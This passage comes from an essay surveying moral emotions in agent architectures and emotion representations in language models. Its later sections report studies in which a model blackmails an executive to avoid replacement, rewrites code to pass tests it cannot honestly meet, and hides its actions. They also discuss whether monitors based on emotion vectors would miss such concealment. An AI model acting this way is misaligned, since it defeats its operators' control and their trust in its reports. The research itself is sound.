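A designer could also use DCEC to make an emotion the condition of a duty, because the condition in O can be any formula. For example, the robot ought to help the visitor if it pities her. A duty to feel remorse is harder to write, because in the published grammar O can require only that an action happen or not happen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord depart from this restriction in their trolley example, where the duty is that two people not die, so a designer could probably relax it for remorse too.

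The group does not seem to have taken either step in later work. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues listed what a logic for ethics needs, including beliefs and intentions tied to particular times and a way for agents to have beliefs about themselves. They added that some ethical theories may also need uncertainty and counterfactuals, but did not include emotions. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes a simulation in which an AI blocks a person's action because it is ethically impermissible. The AI's verdict depends on an ethical theory its designers assume from the start.

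## How have emotions been used in agents that follow norms?

In the DCEC papers, a robot could learn new habits through admiration, but it did not acquire new duties that way. In other researchers' agents, an emotion, or a variable named after one, affects more directly whether the agent follows norms. It can remove a robot's permissions, penalise misconduct, help the agent choose between duties or trigger deliberation. Many of these variables are so simple that a designer could rename them without changing how the program works. An ordinary penalty or priority might therefore have produced the same behaviour, but few researchers have tested this.

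### Guilt that removes permissions

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam presented the ethical adaptor, a component for military robots that can use lethal force. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how it works alongside a second component, the ethical governor. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral and its controller orders an attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The adaptor deals with attacks that pass this check but do more damage than the robot predicted.

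After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. If the damage is worse by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total called guilt:

guilt added = a × (weighted damage + τ − θ)

The factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important, τ is an input from the human operator, and θ is the robot's own threshold for guilt. In a worked example, a drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues leave τ and θ out of the calculation, which gives:

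| Kind of damage | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows measure how badly the robot underestimated the damage. The total is 77, and a is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, so the attack adds 57.75 to the robot's guilt.

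Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, with the lowest thresholds for the most destructive weapons. When its guilt is at 57.75, the drone can no longer use its guided bombs, so it attacks the next target with missiles. That attack causes further civilian casualties, which raise its guilt to the maximum of 100, and all its weapons shut down. Guilt can't fall during a mission, but an operator can override the adaptor by taking responsibility for doing so.

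One could write the last step as F(fire | guilt ≥ 100), a prohibition with an emotion as its condition. The adaptor then closely resembles the invented duty O(help | pity). But this guilt is a tally of damage, and Arkin and colleagues note that the word refers only to the value of a variable, not to anything the robot experiences. If they had called the variable "excess damage", the program would have been the same, and the drone would have lost the same weapons at the same moments.

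Arkin and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept with arbitrary numbers. It does not compare the adaptor with a simpler rule, such as grounding the drone after its first serious misjudgement, which would have prevented the second attack in the example. An experiment could test whether the adaptor protects civilians better than such a rule.

The weights also make this guilt unusual, because deaths the drone predicts add little to it. If the drone had correctly predicted two civilian deaths, and the target was important enough to justify them under its rules, the attack would have added at most 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to its guilt. The drone could have made 66 such attacks before the next one shut down its weapons. Arkin and colleagues intend guilt to respond only to unintended effects. Similarly, in EL, a deliberate wrong with foreseen results produces no shame. Guilt in the adaptor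 also depends on the mission's importance. When importance is high, a is 0.5, so the two unexpected deaths and the damaged building would add only 38.5.

Arkin and colleagues describe guilt as the recognition that a particular act was bad, which gives the agent a chance to act better next time. The adaptor instead adds all the acts together and restricts the robot in general, so it works more like a loss of trust. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could trace the causes of the guilt and add new prohibitions, but had not implemented it. The review would let the robot learn what it had done wrong as well as how much damage it had caused.

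The adaptor has no variable for compassion, partly because Arkin and colleagues found few models of it to build on. They argue that a robot that obeys the laws of war already exhibits compassion, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. If so, a rule can sometimes serve in place of a moral emotion. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin still hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children or elderly people. The case for emotion may be stronger there, because no code for the care of a frightened patient is as detailed as the laws of war.

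### Guilt as a cost

Guilt might also help a population of agents to cooperate. Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues have studied this in simulations where successful strategies spread by imitation. Suppose robots from different companies share a hospital lift. In each round, two robots meet, and each can release the lift for the other or hold on to it. Releasing it lowers a robot's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the other's by b = 2. Each robot does better by holding the lift, whatever the other does, but both do better if both release it than if both hold it. This is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which releasing the lift is cooperation and holding it is defection.

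*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models a population in which some agents can feel guilt. These agents lose γ each time they defect and punish themselves. Some then switch to cooperation, and others go on defecting. Guilt can be social or non-social. An agent with social guilt feels guilty only if its partner also feels guilty after doing wrong, and it loses an additional γs for keeping track of this.

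The table applies these rules to ten rounds, with γ = 2 and γs = 0.1. The three guilty types all begin by defecting.

| Type of agent | Total with a partner of its own type | Total with an agent that always defects without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects, no guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, switches to cooperation | 7 | −11 |
| Social guilt, switches to cooperation | 6.9 | −1 |
| Non-social guilt, goes on defecting | −20 | −20 |

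The agent with non-social guilt switches to cooperation after one round, and a guiltless partner then exploits it nine times. The agent with social guilt detects that its partner has no guilt, so it has none either and keeps defecting. It loses only the payoff it gives up to observe its partner. This fits the group's earlier result that guilt leads to cooperation only if it is mutual, which *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises.

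Over Ω rounds, social guilt with reform is more likely to take over a population of guiltless defectors than the reverse if

γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

In the lift example this means γ + 11γs < 9, which sets an upper limit on γ. There is also a lower limit, because unless γ is greater than c, an agent can feel guilty, go on defecting and still be better off. With a social cost of 0.1, γ can range from just over 1 to 7.9. With a social cost of 0.5, it can range only from about 1.06 to 3.5, and with a social cost of 0.8, no value of γ meets both requirements.

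Even within this range, guilty agents do not always win. Agents that always cooperate lose no payoff to guilt, so they can displace the guilty agents once defectors are rare. Defectors can then return by exploiting these cooperators. When every agent can meet every other, social guilt does best if its cost is close to c, and non-social guilt does not survive. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated agents that meet only their neighbours, on a grid of 900 agents and in networks of 1,000 where a few agents have many connections. In these simulations, cooperative agents formed clusters that protected some of them from defectors. Guilt and cooperation then survived over a wider range of costs, and even non-social guilt could persist.

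In these models, guilt is a penalty that an agent imposes on itself and, for some agents, a change of behaviour. Calling it a fine instead would not change any number in the table. The simulations therefore support the claim that a self-imposed penalty can help cooperation spread under fairly specific conditions, but they give no reason to think that the penalty has to be an emotion.

Penalties from other agents can work too. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study in which language models played the agents, reports that defectors took over by the second iteration when the set-up gave no explicit values for punishment. Higher punishment costs moved the agents to cooperative strategies. The study did not compare punishment with guilt, and a fair comparison would have to include the effort and resources needed to detect and punish offenders.

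Social guilt is also an odd model for the ward robot's duties. It suits a robot that deals with rivals who might exploit it. But if the ward robot breaks its promise to Ana, its remorse should not depend on whether Ana feels guilty when she does something wrong. A hospital that owns all its robots could program them to share the lift instead of waiting for a cooperative strategy to spread.

### Apologies without reform

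The simulations include agents that feel guilty but keep defecting. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in language models. They told two copies of a model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and gave a reason. After seeing the other's decision, each chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

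The next table covers cases in which one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Claude did not apologise in this situation, it cooperated only 41% of the time, so its apologies partly predicted what it would do. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After both copies had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the cases where it apologised and 94% of those where it didn't. It also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 such trials without information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then both defected.

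The reasons the models gave were no better a guide. When a copy that had defected gave repairing trust as its reason, both copies cooperated next in about 74% of cases for Claude and 23% for Mistral.

These apologies carried no penalty. In the guilt model, γ would be zero, and a guilty defector would be at no disadvantage. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which an apologiser could offer compensation by taking some of its partner's penalty points. After a one-sided defection, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini preceded mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not, so a penalty alone was evidently not enough. The points also mattered rather little, because the experiment ended after the next choice and they had no further use.

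Ufeoshi and colleagues measured what the models wrote and chose, and made no claim about remorse. The models also decided when to apologise, so we can't tell from the figures whether apologising changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers could test this by delivering some apologies and withholding others at random. The results are a reason to judge the ward robot's apology to Ana by whether her next dose arrives on time.

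### Other agents' reproach and anger

An agent may also keep a norm because it expects others to reproach it. Shaheed and Cunningham, in *Agents making moral decisions*, combined OCC with the stages of moral reasoning that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg identified in interviews. They used three of his six stages and gave each its own emotions:

- At stage 2, an agent follows its own interest and cares about joy and distress.
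- At stage 3, it also wants approval, so it cares about being admired or reproached. Shaheed and Cunningham added these two emotions to the OCC list.
- At stage 4, it also judges its own actions by laws and other standards, so it cares about pride and shame.

Before acting, an agent predicts the emotions that each plan would produce, in itself and in others. It prefers the plan that does better at the highest stage. The emotions have no intensities, so even slight shame at stage 4 outweighs any amount of distress at stage 2.

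The program was tested on two children's stories. In the first, three pigs decide whether to build a house of straw, sticks or brick. Building with brick takes effort, and that effort causes more distress than having a house of any kind causes joy. Pigs at stage 2 always build with straw or sticks, and pigs at stage 4 always build with brick. A pig at stage 3 builds with brick only if it believes that another pig will judge it. This neatly models conformity and its weakness, which is that the norm isn't followed when nobody is watching.

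The published rule for comparing plans does not quite give these results. It ranks plan A above plan B if A has a good emotion at a higher stage than any emotion found only in B, or if B has a bad emotion at a higher stage than any emotion found only in A. For a pig at stage 4, the brick plan brings pride and the straw plan brings shame. Both emotions are at stage 4, so the rule, read literally, ranks neither plan above the other. Comparing good emotions only with good ones, and bad emotions only with bad ones, does give the reported choices.

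The other story is about the pied piper, who offers to rid a town of rats for money. When the villagers refuse to pay him, he leads their children away. Shaheed and Cunningham varied the piper's stage and the stage he believed the villagers had reached:

| Piper's stage | Villagers' stage, as he sees it | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | They agree, and the villagers pay |
| 2 | 4 | They agree, and the villagers pay |
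| 3 or 4 | 2 | They agree, and the villagers pay, but only if he is able to take the children |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | No agreement |

In the third row, the villagers do not care about doing right, but they stay honest because they can predict the piper's anger and what he would do about it. He never has to actually become angry. In the last row, the piper has no standard that the villagers could violate, so he would not be angry if they cheated him. Without anger, he doesn't consider revenge and has nothing to deter them with.

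No setting reproduced the original story, in which the villagers make a promise and break it. The agents evaluate a whole plan before they start, and they assume that others know how moral they are, so an agent that planned to cheat would expect the piper to know.

The pigs would build the same houses if the designer deleted pride, shame and joy and simply ranked obeying their standards above approval, and approval above comfort. Similarly, a known rule such as "take the children if the villagers don't pay" would deter the villagers as well as the piper's anger does. Shaheed and Cunningham did not run these versions. The strict ranking is also risky on a hospital ward. Suppose a robot would feel shame about blocking a corridor, but only distress about patients walking into a fire. It would keep the corridor clear when it should block it to stop the patients, unless someone had added a standard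 about fires.

### Choosing between duties

Moral Coppélia, a system by Matthijs Pontier, Johan Hoorn and a colleague, combines a calculation about moral principles with a model of affect. It addresses two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley case, someone can save five people by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept the switch and reject the push, although each action saves five people and kills one. The system could reproduce this difference only when the moral calculation was combined with the model of affect.

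Unlike the other systems described so far, this one was compared with and without affect. The comparison measures how well the program imitates people's answers, not whether those answers are right. A single penalty could also separate the switch case from the push case. Suppose each life is worth 1, so either action scores 5 − 1 = 4. If pushing someone carries a penalty of 6, the switch still scores 4 and the push scores −2. Calling the penalty an emotion does not change the result. A model of affect would have an advantage if it could predict people's answers to new dilemmas without a new penalty for each.

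*EEGS* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2020) describes the Ethical Emotion Generation System, a program for social robots and virtual characters that uses ethical reasoning to determine which emotion an agent ends up with. The program records who did what to whom and evaluates the event against goals, standards and attitudes, as in OCC. The result depends on context. Helping is usually good, but if your best friend helps your worst enemy, you may well be angry. Mood and personality then affect how strong each emotion is.

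Ojha and colleagues believe that an agent with conflicting emotions about an event may make poor decisions. Some programs select the strongest emotion, and others blend the emotions. EEGS uses ethical standards that it builds up from its interactions to choose among the emotions. Suppose the ward robot's anger at Ben has a strength of 6 and its pity for the visitor has a strength of 5. If the robot selected the strongest emotion, it would turn to the visitor with an angry face. With ethical reasoning, it could select pity instead.

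Reducing everything to one emotion is useful for choosing an expression, since the visitor will see only one face, but it is less clearly useful for choosing an action. If the robot can use its standards to work out that pity is the right emotion, it may also be able to use them to work out that it should help, in which case the emotion adds nothing. The reduction can also discard something the robot needs. A robot that has saved the visitor and broken its promise has grounds for both gratification and remorse. If it keeps only the gratification, it loses its reminder to apologise to Ana.

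The standards in EEGS also change with the way people treat the agent. This lets a robot adapt to its ward, but if patients cheered whenever Ben got into trouble, the robot might learn that gloating is acceptable. Ojha and colleagues set out the model's formulas in their article and leave evaluation to other publications. In a direct test, people would rate the behaviour of two robots, one using EEGS and one ranking the same emotions in a fixed order.

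Stories are another way to represent competing duties. Lombardo and Osella (2021), in *A rule-based model of emotion appraisal for narratives*, give each character values, which an event can put at stake or make safe. Their example is Brecht's play *Mother Courage and Her Children*, about a woman who sells goods to soldiers and values both her children's safety and her business. When two recruiters take an interest in her sons, the children's safety is at stake. This gives her a reason to distract the recruiters, but her plan fails. The program computes fear for her children, distress about the failed plan, and hope for one of the recruiters.

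The model derives emotions but doesn't need them to explain what characters do. The values at stake already explain why Mother Courage acts, and deleting the rules for emotions would not remove her plan from the description of the play. The emotions matter because they help an audience follow what happens. Lombardo and Osella applied the model to sample fragments of drama, which is a reasonable way to demonstrate that use but doesn't test whether emotions improve decisions.

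Representing values could still help the ward robot. Ben's bed puts the promise to Ana at stake, and the collapse the visitor's safety. Ranking the two would then settle what to do. The model's pity would be a poor substitute for that ranking because, as in GAMYGDALA, it depends on liking the sufferer.

### Deciding when to think and when to act

A BDI agent has to decide how often to reconsider its plans. Constant reconsideration leaves little time to act, but a robot that never reconsiders will drive into Ben's bed. In 2010, Steunebrink and colleagues proposed using hope, fear, joy and distress to narrow the agent's choices by focusing its attention on what is important at the time. For example, the robot could continue with its route while it hopes to reach Ana by noon, and start looking for another when it fears it won't.

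This use of emotion avoids several of the earlier difficulties. Fear doesn't change what the robot owes Ana, so a mistaken fear only wastes a little planning time. However, a simple threshold would probably work as well. If fear arises when the estimated chance of success falls below 50%, then "replan below 50%" is the same rule. An emotion would be more useful than a threshold if it combined several signals, such as the chance of failure, the harm that failure would do and the time left, in a way that led to fewer late deliveries.

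An agent can also use appraisal without having emotions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes this kind of design for assistants that accompany a person all day and must decide when to act without being asked. In one example, an assistant receives a critical warning from the user's work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It should raise the warning now, mention the inactivity at the next pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first.

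Ferreira calls this the activation problem. An appraisal step weighs what matters, given the assistant's commitments and the situation of the person it serves. A gate then determines whether the assistant should act, ask, monitor, defer or refrain. The gate also accounts for how uncertain the assistant is and what it has authority to do under a mandate that the person can revoke.

Keeping importance apart from authority would help on the ward. The robot might correctly judge that a patient's pain is very serious, but it still has no permission to give her morphine. If strong pity could override that limit, the robot would be most likely to exceed its authority in the worst cases. Under Ferreira's scheme, the seriousness of the pain affects how urgently the robot calls a nurse, but the mandate still forbids it to give morphine. The wider range of responses also makes some conflicts easier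 to resolve. When the visitor collapses, the robot can call for help and ask whether someone else can take Ana's medicine, which may allow it to meet both duties.

Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, presents the proposal as a theory and reports no experiments. Much of the proposal depends on how well the appraisal step can rank events that nobody anticipated. For familiar events, a hospital could write a priority list in an afternoon. One could compare the appraisal step with such a list by giving both the same week of alerts from a real ward, including some that nobody foresaw when writing the list, and counting the emergencies each missed and the times each interrupted someone needlessly.

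## Do emotion representations in language models affect their choices?

In most of the programs described so far, a designer wrote the rules the agent used to appraise events. Nobody writes such rules for a large language model. It learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a huge collection of mostly human writing, and further training shapes it into an assistant. If it has learned to associate blame with anger, no line of code records the link, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers or from the numbers it computes while producing them.

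### Models' judgements about emotions

A model can follow appraisal rules if someone supplies them. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) describes giving ChatGPT rules based on OCC and asking it to apply only those. ChatGPT predicted ten of twelve emotions correctly, missing fears-confirmed and disappointment. This result doesn't show that it had already learned the rules.

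Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, left the rules out. They wrote 432 short stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, each set in a business deal, a relationship or the game show that Houlihan and colleagues used. The stories varied in what the two people chose, whether the main character thought the result was fair, and who was accountable for it. Four models each picked the character's most likely emotion from a list of six. Their answers matched appraisal theory in 52.0% to 57.9% of cases, while random guessing would match in about 17%.

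The models' ratings depended mainly on outcome and fairness, and accountability made little difference. Gemma, for example, rated anger highly whenever a story mentioned unfairness, whatever the outcome. A model that does the same might rate Ana as angry about a burst pipe that was nobody's fault if she called the delay unfair.

Three of the four models were small, and newer ones may do better. The answer key also came from theory rather than from people's ratings of these stories, so some answers counted as errors could reflect mistakes in the theory.

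In the 2026 revision of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans and eight models rated 270 everyday scenarios on seventeen appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. Each scenario named one of fifteen emotions, as in "and you felt guilt". On a scale where 1 is perfect, a classifier trained to identify the emotion from the ratings alone scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'.

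The models' ratings separated emotions more clearly than people's did, and varied less from one case of guilt to the next. The ratings also agreed more across models than across groups of people. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had some of the most distinct categories. Leaving the emotion's name out of the prompt made the categories slightly less distinct, but they were still more distinct than people's.

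Part of this gap might reflect disagreement among the participants, since only about four people rated each scenario, but the researchers report that their results hold when they control for this sampling noise. In this respect the models resemble an OCC program, in which every case of remorse meets the same conditions. If Ana feels guilty in an unusual way, a model may respond to the textbook version of guilt instead of hers.

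### How researchers extracted emotion vectors

A model can predict Ana's anger without having anything like anger itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic, to find out whether emotion concepts affect the model's own behaviour.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that went with particular emotions:

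1. They listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had the model write twelve stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
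5. They removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the stories about desperation averaged (5, 2) and the stories about all emotions averaged (3, 2), subtracting the second average from the first would give (2, 0) as the vector for "desperate". A new text with a larger first activation would then count as more desperate. Researchers can also add the vector to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering, to see whether the model behaves differently. In this example, steering would change (3, 2) to (5, 2).

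The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number in the message changes. In another version, the user feels great because the pain has gone, but the "terrified" vector is still more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. This looks like appraisal, since the response depends on what the dose means for the user and not on the mood of the message.

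### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect which activities the model chooses. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked it to choose between them in every possible pair and order (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions). They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess that is based on wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

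Activities that activated "blissful" tended to have high preference scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). To test whether the vectors affected preferences, the researchers steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also had larger effects.

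This is good evidence that the vectors influence stated preferences, but weaker evidence that they influence conduct, because the model only answered questions about the activities and never did them. Steering with a strong signal of bliss might also make a description of fraud more appealing to the model, somewhat as adding the word "delightful" might. In OCC terms, that would be a change in the appraisal, not an effect of an emotion that followed from it.

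### Blackmail and cheating

The more worrying results concern misconduct. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does this.

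The "desperate" vector activated as the model read the executive's pleading emails, and rose sharply when the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Steering with "desperate" increased the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

Other emotions had less straightforward effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if hesitation had been holding the model back. A designer therefore can't assume that reducing negative emotions improves behaviour.

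Anthropic also set the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The model's correct solution was too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists, which researchers call reward hacking. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

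When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", cheating increased by about as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. So the emotion a model displays is a poor guide to what is influencing it. Suppose a language model controls the ward robot, and Ben's bed is still jammed across the corridor at 11:58. The robot might falsely mark the medicine as delivered and calmly explain the entry.

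Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, but not how much the vector contributed when the unsteered model chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Desperation here affects whether the agent follows a norm but doesn't change the norm itself, as with anticipated guilt in Taverner and colleagues' driver. An experiment more relevant to moral emotions would steer the model with the "guilty" vector after it had cheated and count how often it admitted cheating.

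### What the vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions. They stress that this does not imply any feeling, and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in people.

The vectors are also local, meaning they track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write, which may be the user's, a story character's or the assistant's. In one comparison, activity at the end of the user's message was barely correlated with activity just before the reply (0.11). "Loving" rose before the reply in every case, even when the user had called the assistant's last answer useless. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that would count as a mood. The model could still keep track of an emotion by attending to earlier tokens, without storing a mood as a number the way FAtiMA does.

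When the researchers looked for the main ways in which the 171 vectors differ, the first was close to valence and the second to arousal. Their correlations with human ratings of 45 of the emotions were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The researchers were not surprised, because a much simpler analysis of the words might give a similar result. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found valence and arousal in the emotion features of Gemma and Llama models, in both English and Chinese. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found that Llama, OLMo and Ministral models encode emotions in similar directions across eight sets of texts in five languages.

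Valence and arousal alone do not capture OCC's distinctions. Fear and anger, for example, are both negative and usually intense, but OCC separates them by what they are about. The first two directions account for only 41% of the variation among Anthropic's vectors, so the remaining 59% could reflect such differences. Anger and sadness fall into different clusters, but the clusters don't show whether blame distinguishes them.

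No published work seems to have tested whether a model internally separates reactions to events, actions and objects. The closest is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports training simple detectors, called probes, to read appraisals from a model's activations. In the later layers, the probes could recover appraisals such as pleasantness and other-agency (how far someone else is responsible for what happened). *Too Categorical to be Human* cites work by Tak and colleagues in which changing a model's appraisal representations also changed the emotion it inferred.

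OCC requires more for reproach than another person's responsibility for an event, because a person can be responsible without having done anything blameworthy. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wanted help getting young, poorer users with "high-spending behavior" to engage more, and the "angry" vector became active as the model identified the harm. Under OCC, this would count as reproach, or as anger if the harm also distressed the model. The example doesn't show which of the two the vector tracks.

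Researchers could test this directly by writing many sets of three stories set on the ward, in which the same delay upsets Ana. A burst pipe causes the delay in the first story, and a careless porter causes it in the second. In the third, the porter causes it by blocking the corridor to let a resuscitation team through. If the model's representation of "angry" were much more active for the careless porter than for the other two causes, the model would be distinguishing blame from both bad luck and mere causation.

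### Steering other models

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a method they call E-STEER. They adjusted valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10, rather than using separate vectors for fear or joy. To find where to intervene, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared features between prompts that described the same task with different emotions.

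The table gives their best settings for two kinds of test. In one, an agent built on the model planned and carried out tasks with several steps. In the other, attackers used prompts to try to get harmful answers.

| Dimension | Best setting for agent tasks | Gain in success over neutral | Best setting for safety | Reduction in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% | −3 | 52.7% |
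| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% | −3 | 21.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% | +6 | 68.3% |

The agent performed best on its tasks at moderate settings and worse towards the extremes. Higher arousal helped with these tasks, but lower arousal made answers safer, so no single setting suits both. The largest safety gain, at high dominance, is less impressive than it looks because the model often said it could not answer, which is safe but of little use to a patient with a question.

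As a check, Sun and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features, and performance varied 70.9% less, so the features they had selected do matter. However, they picked the best of several settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains, and those settings might do less well on new tasks. They also acknowledge that the three dimensions are not fully independent.

*Gemotions*, an informal replication that has not been peer reviewed, applied Anthropic's method to the open model Gemma4-31B. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes are in the direction Anthropic found, but they are small. With 100 runs per condition, for example, a difference of three points could easily be chance. These figures can't support the write-up's claim that the spread demonstrates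 a causal influence. The high unsteered rate also left little room for an increase, so a better replication would use scenarios in which the unsteered model chooses blackmail about half the time.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions. A model might instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo its actions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperation would also capture having few options left. Steering with that vector would then work because it partly overlaps with the representation that drives the behaviour.

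Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering the model with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it with negative emotions made them rarer. In another set, desperation rose before the model cheated. Peiris sees a tension between these results, since negative emotion seems to protect against one kind of misconduct and lead to another. She also points out that a "perfectionist" vector, which represents a trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". This fits the idea that both put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

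Appraisal theorists don't expect all negative emotions to affect behaviour in the same way, so the tension is a problem only for people who do. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear makes people hesitate while anger makes them confront someone. Peiris replies that if each kind of misconduct can have its own emotion, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. The objection holds unless researchers say in advance which emotion should lead to which behaviour.

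Another of Peiris's examples is less persuasive. Claude Mythos Preview was trying to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" representation rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach, while "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds the satisfaction odd because the model had achieved nothing. But appraisals depend on what an agent believes, which is why Othello was jealous although Desdemona was faithful. OCC would predict satisfaction if the model represented the task as finished.

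The two hypotheses are also less different than they seem, because OCC itself sorts emotions by situation. A representation of "an agent with few options and a lot to lose" is close to how an appraisal theorist would describe desperation.

The difference matters most for monitoring. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" as an early warning of misconduct. If Peiris is right, this would miss misconduct that doesn't resemble any human emotion. Her main example is two episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic's report describes active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion during these episodes, but gives no readings for emotion vectors. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they were flat while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would have missed the concealment. She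 has not run this test, which needs access to the model's activations.

### Emotional wording and moral verdicts

Emotion can also come from the wording of a prompt. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 everyday situations on which people's moral views differ, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They made two versions of each, one in which the narrator mentions a positive emotion, such as "Feeling joy", and one with a negative emotion, such as "Feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

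Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, with average shifts of +1.21 and −1.15, and much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a second set of questions, about what people can reasonably expect from others, emotional wording reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. People rating such situations did not show these systematic shifts.

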